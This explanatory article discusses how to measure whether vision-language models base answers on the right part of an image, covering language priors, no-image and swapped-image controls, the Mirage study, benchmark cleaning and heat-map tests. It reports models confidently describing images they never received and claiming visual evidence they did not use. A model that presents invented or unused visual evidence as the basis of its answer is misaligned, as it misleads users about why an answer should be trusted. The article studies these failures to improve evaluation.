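# Grading Visual Grounding Separately from Answer Accuracy in Vision-Language Models

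## What does it mean for an answer to rest on the right visual evidence?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A common way to test one is visual question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) defines this task as correctly answering a question about an image in ordinary language. The usual score is answer accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Visual grounding means basing an answer on the part of the image that settles the question, and a model can have high accuracy but poor grounding.

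### Four outcomes for one question

Suppose a photograph of a city street shows a red fire hydrant at the curb, with a red car and a yellow taxi behind it, and the question is "What color is the fire hydrant?" The right visual evidence is the hydrant itself. The answer may be right or wrong, and either way it may be based on the hydrant or on something else.

| | Answer rests on the hydrant | Answer rests on something else |
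|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "Red," read off the hydrant | "Red," because hydrants usually are, or because the car is |
| Wrong answer | "Orange," from the hydrant, with the shade misjudged | "Yellow," taken from the taxi |

Answer accuracy counts correct answers, whether or not they rest on the right visual evidence. The scoring rule that *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced along with the task is typical. Ten people answer each question, and a model's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave the same answer. Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers to ask only questions that require the image, but this kind of score cannot show whether the instruction worked.

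Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly both score 80%, even if one uses the right evidence for 75 of those answers and the other for 30. Adding a separate score for evidence gives only a range for how often a model both answers correctly and uses the right evidence. If it is right on 80 of the 100 questions and uses the right evidence on 60, it could do both on anywhere from 40 to 60. Finding the exact number requires checking the answer and the evidence together on each question. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for scoring answers and locations independently, often on different datasets.

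The upper right cell occurs in practice. *VisProve* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions about scientific documents and mark their sources, includes a case where the system ranks the items in a chart correctly but draws its evidence box over the prose next to the chart. The paper also notes that a page may contain valid evidence that its annotators did not mark. *SIEVES* (2026) sorts answers into the same four cells and does not count this one as a success, because the system has given the user no good reason to trust the answer.

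Well-grounded answers that count as wrong, in the lower left cell, are easier to overlook. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) write in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* that this can happen because the model's visual features were poor or because it answered "boy" where the answer key has "man." They therefore judge grounding without considering correctness, then cross-tabulate the two.

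### Being right without looking

A model can land in the upper right cell by relying on a language prior, a tendency to give the answer that is likely from the question's wording or general knowledge alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) reports how often such answers would be correct on the dataset of Agrawal and colleagues. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is," and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many." For questions beginning "Do you see a," answering "yes" every time, without the image or the rest of the question, would score 87%. This is partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and people seldom ask whether an image contains an object, such as a clock tower, unless it does.

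Other regularities come from the world rather than from how people wrote the questions. Hudson and Manning (2019) note in *GQA* that most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. They also argue that an educated guess is reasonable, for a person or a machine, when no other information is available. If a parked van hid the hydrant, "red" would be a sensible reply. The problem arises when the picture shows the answer and the model still answers from habit. Nasr Azadani and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "two" when an animal has three visible legs. On ordinary pictures the habit does no visible harm, which is why Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) call it a silent failure in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*.

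The design of these models allows this habit. In the common design that Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) describe in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a vision encoder divides the image into small square patches, perhaps 14 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts these lists into a form that a language model can process together with the question to write the answer. The language model has usually been trained on far more text than the combined system gets in paired images and text, by several orders of magnitude according to *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025). It can produce a fluent, likely answer from the question alone, and nothing in the design forces it to use the patches.

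A language prior is not the only reason an answer can be correct but ungrounded. Reich and colleagues split grounding into two requirements. The image has to affect the answer, and that effect has to come from the relevant part of the image. A model that says "red" because of the car meets only the first. If a model receives the visual material in stages and answers correctly before the evidence arrives, the answer cannot have come from that evidence. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) labels such answers "ungrounded correct."

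### Saying where the evidence is

Checking the columns of the table requires a record of where the evidence is. The evidence region is the part of an image that annotators mark as needed to answer a question. It is usually a box, which is a rectangle given by its corner coordinates, or a mask, which is the exact set of pixels belonging to the object. A box around the hydrant includes some sidewalk that a mask would leave out. Some questions need many regions. One item in VISTAQA has 57 masks, and most items like this are counting questions.

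The standard measure of how well two regions agree is intersection over union, or IoU. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats each box as a set of pixels and divides the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

IoU ranges from 0, for regions that do not overlap, to 1, for identical regions. Suppose the annotators' box around the hydrant is 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, and a model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. Each box has an area of 20,000 pixels. The overlap is 50 × 200 = 10,000 pixels, the union is 20,000 + 20,000 − 10,000 = 30,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.33, even though half of the model's box is on target. Boxes of the wrong size also score lower. A box around an entire 640 × 480 photograph contains the whole hydrant but scores about 0.07, and a box that lies inside the annotators'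 box but fills only a quarter of it scores 0.25.

Evidence regions come from three kinds of procedure. In the first, people draw them. For several image types in VISTAQA, a segmentation program proposed masks, and annotators refined or redrew those that missed the right object. Other people checked that the question, answer and mask fit together.

Drawing regions is slow, so a second procedure derives them from a list of what is in the scene. For GQA, Hudson and Manning started from scene graphs, which record each object in a photograph with its box, its attributes and its relations to other objects. A program generated questions by moving through the graph, so each question came with the steps needed to answer it and pointers to the objects involved. This let them attach regions to millions of questions.

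The third procedure records where people look. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave people a blurred picture, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only as much of the picture as someone else would need to answer. An earlier version withheld the answer, and people counting players would stop at two and never uncover the third. A second group then tried to answer from the partly sharpened pictures, to check that the regions contained enough information. *ChartGaze* (2025) uses eye tracking instead, on questions about charts. These procedures will not always pick out the same region for the same question, and people can reasonably dispute which region is right.

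### Three things "grounded" can mean

Researchers use "grounded" to make at least three claims about a model, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The most common claim is that the model can say where something is. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit define visual grounding as the ability to locate objects, regions or concepts in an image that match a piece of text. Many current models do this by writing a box's four coordinates as ordinary digits. A model grounded in this sense can draw a box around the hydrant in the street photograph on request.

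Another claim concerns the model's internals, such as its attention weights, which set how much each patch contributes at a given step of the computation. The grounding score in GQA adds up the attention on the region the question or answer refers to. A high total shows that the internal signals concentrate on the hydrant, but not how the model then used them. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes cases in which attention is on the right region and the answer is still wrong.

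The third claim is that the answer depends on what is in the region. For example, if the hydrant had been blue, the model would have said "blue." *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses "grounded" only in this sense, for answers whose support depends on a specific place in the image. This claim is the closest of the three to visual grounding as defined at the start, but also the hardest to establish, because it concerns what would have happened with a different picture.

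A model's ability to point to the right evidence doesn't show whether it used that evidence to answer. Asked the color of a hydrant, a model might say "red" out of habit and still locate the hydrant easily when asked to point to it. Another model might base its answer entirely on the hydrant but fail to draw a usable box around it because its training didn't include writing coordinates.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

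A box or a map of attention, offered as the reason for an answer, is an explanation of that answer, and research on explaining language models has a pair of terms for what can go wrong with one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. For images, a plausible explanation matches what people regard as the right evidence. (GQA also has a "plausibility" score, but that one measures whether an answer makes sense for the question, as red does for an apple and purple does not.)

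If a model answers "red" from a learned association and then draws a box around the hydrant, the box is a plausible explanation, because anyone looking at it would agree that the hydrant shows the answer. It is not faithful, because the model didn't get its answer from the hydrant. If a model instead got "red" from the parked car, and an analysis method correctly highlights the car, that explanation is faithful even though it looks absurd. It is also more useful than the box, because it shows that the model relied on the wrong object.

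Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings measure plausibility, as do comparisons with human labels, which reflect what a model should have used. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be objectively correct and still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

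Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly either, because they cannot observe a model's decision process. They rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That standard seems sensible here too, since the same model may use the image to answer about the hydrant but guess about the tomato.

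### Location tests and dependence tests

Tests of visual grounding fall into two families. Location tests compare the evidence region with the place that the model or a heat map indicates. A heat map scores the importance of each part of an image, and researchers compute it from the model's internals or from the model's responses to changed inputs. The simplest heat-map test is the pointing game from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on the object in question. In other location tests, the model marks its own evidence with a box or mask, and the tester computes the IoU between that area and the evidence region. Some models also crop and enlarge parts of the image while they reason, and a tester can check whether those crops contain the evidence region.

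All of these use a human record of the right evidence as the standard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that plausibility is commonly scored by resemblance to human highlighting. By that reasoning, a good result on a location test is primarily evidence that an explanation is plausible. Whether the explanation is also faithful depends on how the model or the heat map came to indicate that place.

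A dependence test changes the image and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Editing tests alter the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct. If the hydrant is recolored blue, for example, the model should answer "blue." Covering tests hide the evidence, so a model that was using it should no longer give the same answer except by luck. Since any damage to an image may affect a model's answer, a careful tester adds a matched control, which is a change of the same kind and size to an irrelevant part of the image. *Evidence-RL* builds such a comparison into training. It replaces the model's internal representation of a region with an average of the neighboring patches, then compares the effect with that of the same replacement in other regions of equal area.

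Covering tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out. If a shop window reflects the hydrant, the model may still answer "red" from the reflection when the hydrant is covered, even though it used the hydrant itself when the picture was intact.

The crudest dependence test is to ask the same question with the image removed or replaced by another. This requires no agreement on which part of the image contains the evidence. It can detect a model that says a hydrant is "red" because hydrants usually are, but it can't distinguish a model that took the color from a car in the same image from one that looked at the hydrant, because removing the image removes both.

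## How well do models score when the image is missing or swapped?

A tester can remove the image from a question in three ways. The simplest is to send the question without an image. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the wording, the answer options or general knowledge. However, the model may reply that it sees no image, and the tester has to decide how to score that reply. If the tester marks it wrong, a model that often declines to answer will seem to rely on images more than one that always picks an option.

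When the image is replaced with a blank one, usually a gray or black rectangle, the vision encoder still turns patches into numbers, but those numbers contain no information about the scene. Blanking the image and removing it can give similar results. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on geometry problems. It answered 17.5% correctly with the diagrams, 9.0% with gray rectangles and 6.8% with no image.

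The third control pairs the question with another item's image. If the hydrant question comes with a photograph of a yellow hydrant and the model still answers "red," the answer is not based on the color in that photograph. This control can expose a model that needs a real photograph in the prompt but gives much the same answer for any photograph. Its weakness is that the new image may fit the old answer. For example, two chest X-rays can both show no fracture, so "no" is right for both. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) makes the swap harder by choosing images that are easy to confuse with the original.

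The choice of control can change how well grounded a model appears. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question. The model did so for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from another field. All three controls replace the whole image, so even a model that passes them may use the wrong part of the original image.

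### The Mirage study

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt. They wrote 200 questions about images, sent them with no images attached, and had GPT-5 judge whether each reply acknowledged that something was missing. The frontier models they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro, for instance, reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342" when it had received no photograph. Adding a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models.

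These rates depend on the judge. When Ahmed and colleagues ran the same judging prompt with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, human labelers agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. Their test included swapped images, and this judge also counts an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage, so the error may be smaller when there is no image.

A mirage can still contain the right answer, so the study also measured accuracy. It covered six benchmarks and four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, and both Gemini-2.5-Pro and its successor Gemini-3-Pro. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions). The others are MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. Each model answered with the images and again without them, under the same prompt,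 which still referred to the image. The study then computed a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models averaged 70% to 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ran from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top.

Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in the paper do not fit this for Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA, it correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. The two analyses may come from different runs.

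A high mirage score shows that a model could have answered many questions without the image, but not that it ignored the image when it had one. A doctor may be able to guess pneumonia from a patient's history and still read the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images.

### Subtracting chance

The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. For example, a model could score 80% with images and 56% without them on both a test with five options per question and a test with yes/no questions.

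| | Five options | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy without images | 56% | 56% |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 20% | 50% |
| Mirage score | 70% | 70% |
| Score after subtracting chance | 60% | 20% |

The last row uses the correction that Ye and colleagues apply:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

Without images, the model keeps 36 of its 60 points above chance on the five-option test, but only 6 of 30 on the yes/no test, so most of its above-chance accuracy on the yes/no test depended on the images. A model that scores 70% on a yes/no test with images and 50%, which is chance, without them still gets a mirage score of 71%. The VQA-RAD questions in the Mirage study were all yes/no, so that benchmark's score in particular needs to be corrected for chance.

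Correcting for chance lowers the study's scores but doesn't remove the effect. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy when the images were removed. If every question has five options, as the study describes, the correction lowers that figure to 57%. Gemini-3-Pro's falls from 47% to 25%.

Ye and colleagues found larger changes for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its raw ratios were similar on BLINK (a test of visual perception) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (a test of mathematical diagrams), at 83% and 85%, but correction lowered them to 27% and 66%. On MMStar, which Chen, Li and colleagues built in 2024 from questions meant to need the image, the model scored 26.1% without images, against a chance level of 26.9%. Some models also score near chance without images on POPE, A-OKVQA and MME.

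The corrected score requires a chance level, which is not always obvious. HallusionBench questions have yes-or-no answers but do not list them as options, so chance could be taken as zero or one half. The same results give a corrected score of 79% if chance is zero and −26% if it is one half. The score also becomes erratic when a model barely beats chance with the images. InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% on one set of multiple-choice questions where chance was 26.8%, and its corrected score was −244%. Reporting the two accuracies and the chance level alongside any ratio would avoid most of this confusion.

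### Guessing on request and guessing by training

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same image-free questions, but told it the image was missing and asked it to make its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

They infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when the prompt says the image is missing, and otherwise also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. That is possible, but the evidence comes from one model and one change of prompt, and the new prompt also asked for a written reason. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess, and a safer reading of this result is that they will miss some.

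Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose dividing mirages differently, into those where the model answers straight from the text and those where it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. They also looked for signs of mirage behavior when the image is present. They labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. By rephrasing questions slightly, they found pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.

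They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations. Guessing would be right half the time on these pairs. A linear probe on one set of activations reached 72% for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a probe that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 92% and 77%. The activations therefore contain information about the label. But the label is only a proxy, because a model that read the X-ray properly would still get the mirage label if it would have guessed the same answer. The paper leaves a causal test of its two kinds of mirage to future work.

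A model can also learn to guess from a benchmark's questions. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model with no vision encoder, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This result undermines the benchmark, because a model that cannot see images should not come first on it. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models, which may not have had 100,000 practice questions from the same source, and it is no evidence about how the radiologists reached their answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) argues that designers should check for this problem before release by training a text-only model on part of the test set, seeing which of the remaining questions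 it can answer, and rotating the parts. An ordinary no-image test measures only what a model can already guess, so it misses questions that become answerable once a model has learned the test's patterns.

### Deleting the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. It first runs every model in a comparison on the benchmark without images. It then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly and compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

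| Accuracy with images, before → after B-Clean | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% that random guessing would give on five options. The way B-Clean selects questions can produce a score this low. A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question would score 0%, because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, and the model would repeat those wrong answers with the image.

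A model that uses the image some of the time scores in between. Suppose GPT-5.1 repeated its image-free answer on 70% of the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. Those 168 answers would all be wrong by construction. If it got half of the other 72 right, it would have 36 correct answers, or 15%. (The 70% and the half are invented, and other combinations give the same total.) The gap below chance is also small, since random guessing on 240 five-option questions would score this low about one time in 20.

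B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly only with the image. According to the published counts, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly with images. Of these, 37 were among the 240 questions that survived, and the other 604 were deleted. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the deleted questions correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of them wrong without the image and right with it. B-Clean removed these because one of the Gemini models had answered them without the image. GPT-5.1 may have got some of the 148 right by luck, but as a group they are the best evidence in the data that it used the images, and the cleaned benchmark contains only 37 questions of that kind.

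B-Clean also deletes some questions only because a model guessed the answer by luck. If three models guess at random on a five-option test that nobody can answer without the image, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. On a yes/no test the figure is 1 − 0.5³ = 88%. Comparing more models would delete even more questions.

Ahmed and colleagues support this criticism with data. They applied the rule to 4,751 questions from ten datasets, using five models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while five random guessers would have flagged 69.9%. The share of flagged questions therefore can't measure how many are answerable from text. The lower figure doesn't show that the models knew nothing, because GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the image-free questions,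 and an empty reply can't be right by luck.

Asadi and colleagues note that B-Clean may leave in questions that some other model could answer without the image. They also note that its results depend on which models take part, so the accuracies are not absolute and don't apply to models outside the comparison. They offer it only for ranking the models that took part. Even those rankings need care, because the models that changed places had close scores after cleaning. The two that switched on MedXpertQA-MM were about ten questions apart, and the two on MMMU-Pro were about five apart.

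### Real, blank and shuffled medical images

Instead of deleting questions, a tester can keep them all and compare a model's answers to each one under different image conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) did this with 400 questions, 100 from each of four medical benchmarks. Each question appeared with its real image, with a gray square and with a random image from the same benchmark. The paper compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained with reinforcement learning on medical text, and one trained with reinforcement learning on medical images with text. This training rewards a model for correct final answers, however it reaches them.

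Three of their measures use the shuffled images:

- **Visual Reliance Score** is accuracy with real images minus accuracy with shuffled ones.
- **Image Sensitivity** is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the image does, whether or not either answer is right.
- **Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate** is the share of responses in which the model's reasoning makes a visual claim that was not in the question, yet its answer stays the same with the shuffled image.

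| Version of the model | Accuracy | Visual Reliance Score | Image Sensitivity | Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% | 43% |

Reinforcement learning on images and text raised accuracy by about nine questions out of 400, which could be noise, and lowered sensitivity to the image by about 34 questions. In the text-trained version, accuracy barely moved and sensitivity rose slightly.

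On yes/no questions where half the answers are "yes," a model that read every image perfectly would still give the same answer after about half of the swaps. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers ignore the image entirely. Researchers can use Image Sensitivity to compare models on the same questions, but no fixed value indicates good grounding.

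Sensitivity can also disagree with the Visual Reliance Score. On VQA-RAD, training on images and text lowered sensitivity from 43% to 29% but raised the reliance score from 9 points to 17. The paper attributes the higher reliance score to better text shortcuts. The trained model may instead have changed its answer less often but with more effect, since 29 changes made a net difference of 17 correct answers, compared with nine from 43 changes before training. With only 100 questions, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The four benchmarks taken together don't support the second, because reliance and sensitivity fell in about the same proportion.

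The text-trained model's results also warrant caution. On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, it scored higher with shuffled images (65%) than with the real ones (56%), but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. On VQA-RAD, it scored 51% with gray squares, which the paper describes as keeping 81% of its accuracy. If the sampled questions were all yes/no, random guessing would score about 50%.

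The reasoning measure is meant to detect a failure that accuracy can't reveal. In one example, the text-trained model was asked whether the liver was normal, but the shuffled image was a chest X-ray. The model noted that a chest X-ray is poorly suited to judging the liver, then said that the liver appeared normal. The rates in the table are shares of all responses. Among responses that made a visual claim, the image-trained model kept its answer after the swap 61% of the time. An unchanged answer doesn't make the claim false, though, because this measure has the same limit as Image Sensitivity.

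Training can produce a model like this because using the image lowers the usual training loss only a little. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, under the standard loss, the best model that ignores the image has a loss exactly I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model that uses it. This quantity is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If 90% of hydrants in the training data are red and the rest are yellow, seeing the hydrant lowers the loss by only 0.47 bits per question, compared with a full bit if the colors were evenly split.

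Their experiments show a pattern similar to the medical one. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with the correct images raised its accuracy from 49% to 56%. It also led the model to treat 96% of blank or wrong images as valid evidence, up from 45%. Much of this second increase may come from a habit of replying briefly, because telling the original model to answer directly raised that share to 90%.

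Ye and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without diagrams can still produce improvements that depend on having the diagram at test time. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a gray rectangle. When tested with real diagrams, the model showed 52% of the improvement that training with diagrams produced, and a 7-billion-parameter version showed 78%. Most of the smaller model's improvement disappeared when they removed the diagrams at test time.

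## Do heat maps show where a model found its answer?

Removing or swapping a whole image cannot show which part of it a model used, so researchers often use heat maps. They usually overlay a map's importance scores on the photograph as colors, with red for the highest. The scores depend on which calculation researchers choose, and different calculations measure different things, so red on the hydrant does not by itself show that the model used that area to identify the hydrant's color.

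### How to make a heat map

The easiest maps to compute use attention weights. Each layer of a model has several attention heads. Just before the model writes the first word of its answer, each head computes its own weights for the words in the question and the patches of the image. To make a map, a researcher averages each patch's weights across the heads in a layer and puts the average in that patch's position. A model with 32 layers yields 32 maps, so the researcher has to choose a layer or combine several.

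Some patches, called attention sinks, get high weights whatever the question is. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes them as visually irrelevant. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reduces their effect by dividing each patch's attention by the attention it gets when the model is asked simply to describe the image. If a patch on the hydrant gets 0.04 for the color question and 0.01 for the description, its relative attention is 4, while a sink that gets 0.20 both times has a relative attention of 1.

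Other maps use gradients, which measure how much the score for an answer would change if some number inside the network rose slightly. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks, an older kind of image network. These networks compute many coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM turns them into one heat map as follows:

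1. Choose an answer to explain, such as "red," and take the network's score for it.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of that score.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. The average is that feature map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.

Suppose one feature map responds to red surfaces and has a weight of 2, while another responds to yellow surfaces and has a weight of −1. If the hydrant's cell has values of 3 and 0 in the two maps, it scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6. If the taxi's cell has values of 0 and 4, its total is −4, which becomes 0. The red car, with values of 2 and 0, scores 4.

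A heat map depends on which answer the researcher asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering network a photograph of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap and asked what color the hydrant was. The Grad-CAM map for "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. So a map for the correct answer does not explain a wrong answer that the model gave.

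Newer methods apply gradients to the attention heads of vision-language models. For each head, Wahba and colleagues estimate how much the score for a word would fall if that head could not attend to the image. They then build the map from the heads with the largest effects. Their method kept 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads to explain the word "sheep" in one of the model's captions.

The remaining approach is to change the image and record what happens to the output. Shapley-style methods, named after a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, show the model different combinations of image segments and compare each answer with the original one. Suppose the comparison gives these similarities when only the hydrant and the red car can be visible:

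| Visible segments | Similarity to the original answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Hydrant only | 0.9 |
| Car only | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Adding the hydrant raises the similarity by 0.7 when the car is hidden and by 0.4 when it is visible. The hydrant's score is the average of these, 0.55. Adding the car raises the similarity by 0.4 when the hydrant is hidden and by 0.1 when it is visible, so the car's score is 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.8, the difference in similarity between showing both segments and showing neither. With more segments, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added.

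Attention and gradient maps require access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed models. Methods that change the input need only the model's output. For example, *AnswerMap* (2026) cuts an image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether it contains the object in question. A cell gets a high score if the model leans toward "yes" for both its row and its column. The paper includes such maps for GPT-6 Sol, but only as illustrations, and reports no scores for them.

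### The pointing game and its variants

The most common way to grade a heat map is the pointing game from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The tester makes a map for an object known to be in the picture, and its highest point counts as a hit if it lies on any annotated example of the object or within 15 pixels of one. For each kind of object,

accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

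and the overall score is the average across kinds. The tester supplies the correct label, so a map for "hydrant" can score a hit even if the network would have called the object a mailbox.

Selvaraju and colleagues objected that this game tests only a map's precision, because it leaves out objects that aren't in the picture. In their variant, the tester makes maps for the network's five most likely labels. If a map's highest value is below a threshold, its label counts as rejected, and rejecting an object that isn't in the picture is also a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this variant, against 60.30% for the strongest method from the original paper. Selvaraju and colleagues say their variant also measures recall, although credit for correct rejections is closer to specificity.

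Both versions grade a single peak and ignore the rest of the map. The energy-based pointing game, which Wahba and colleagues use, counts all of it:

energy score = importance inside the object's region ÷ total importance

The two scores can disagree. In this map of the street photograph, the hydrant occupies the four cells in bold:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
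| 3 | **9** | **1** | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | **1** | **1** | 2 | 2 |

The highest value, 9, is on the hydrant, so the pointing game records a hit. But the hydrant's cells hold only 12 of the 40 points, for an energy score of 30%. A map with the same value everywhere would score 25%, because the hydrant fills a quarter of the grid. If instead each hydrant cell had a 5, one taxi cell had a 6 and the other cells shared the remaining 14 points, the pointing game would record a miss even though the energy score would rise to 50%.

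### What the scores leave out

A method can do well at the pointing game without looking at the image, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* measured this by always pointing at the center of the picture. The paper ran this test on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC07 and COCO, and on a harder subset of each, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present.

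| Pointing game accuracy | VOC07, all | VOC07, hard | COCO, all | COCO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the center | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| Best heat map in the paper | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

On the full VOC07 set, one established heat-map method scored 68.1% with one of the networks, slightly worse than always pointing at the center. The paper calls the game trivial for images dominated by a large object. A score of 70% could therefore be poor on VOC07 and excellent on COCO. Similarly, the method for captioning models in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) beat the center only slightly on average, though its gains were significant for some kinds of object.

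Always guessing the center of the image is still hard to beat with attention maps from recent models. *AnswerMap* took attention maps from the layer of Qwen3-VL-4B that had worked best in a trial and reduced each map to one point, the average position of its cells weighted by attention. On RefCOCOg, a test of finding objects from descriptions, the point was in the right region 40.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the center of the image. On CAVE, a test of finding oddities in pictures, the figures were 57.2% and 58.1%. Averaging explains part of this, since a map spread over the whole picture has an average position near the middle. But the maps also did poorly without averaging. On RefCOCOg, the cell where the model itself placed the object had a higher attention score than a random cell only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

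The energy score is the share of a heat map's total that falls inside the object. It doesn't rely on one peak, but large objects still raise it. Wahba and colleagues computed it for objects that Qwen3-VL-8B named in its captions. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, the collection that VOC07 belongs to, attention maps scored 30.2%, Grad-CAM maps 28.1%, and the best method 33.5%. These figures are hard to interpret without the average share of the picture that the objects cover, because a flat map would score exactly that share.

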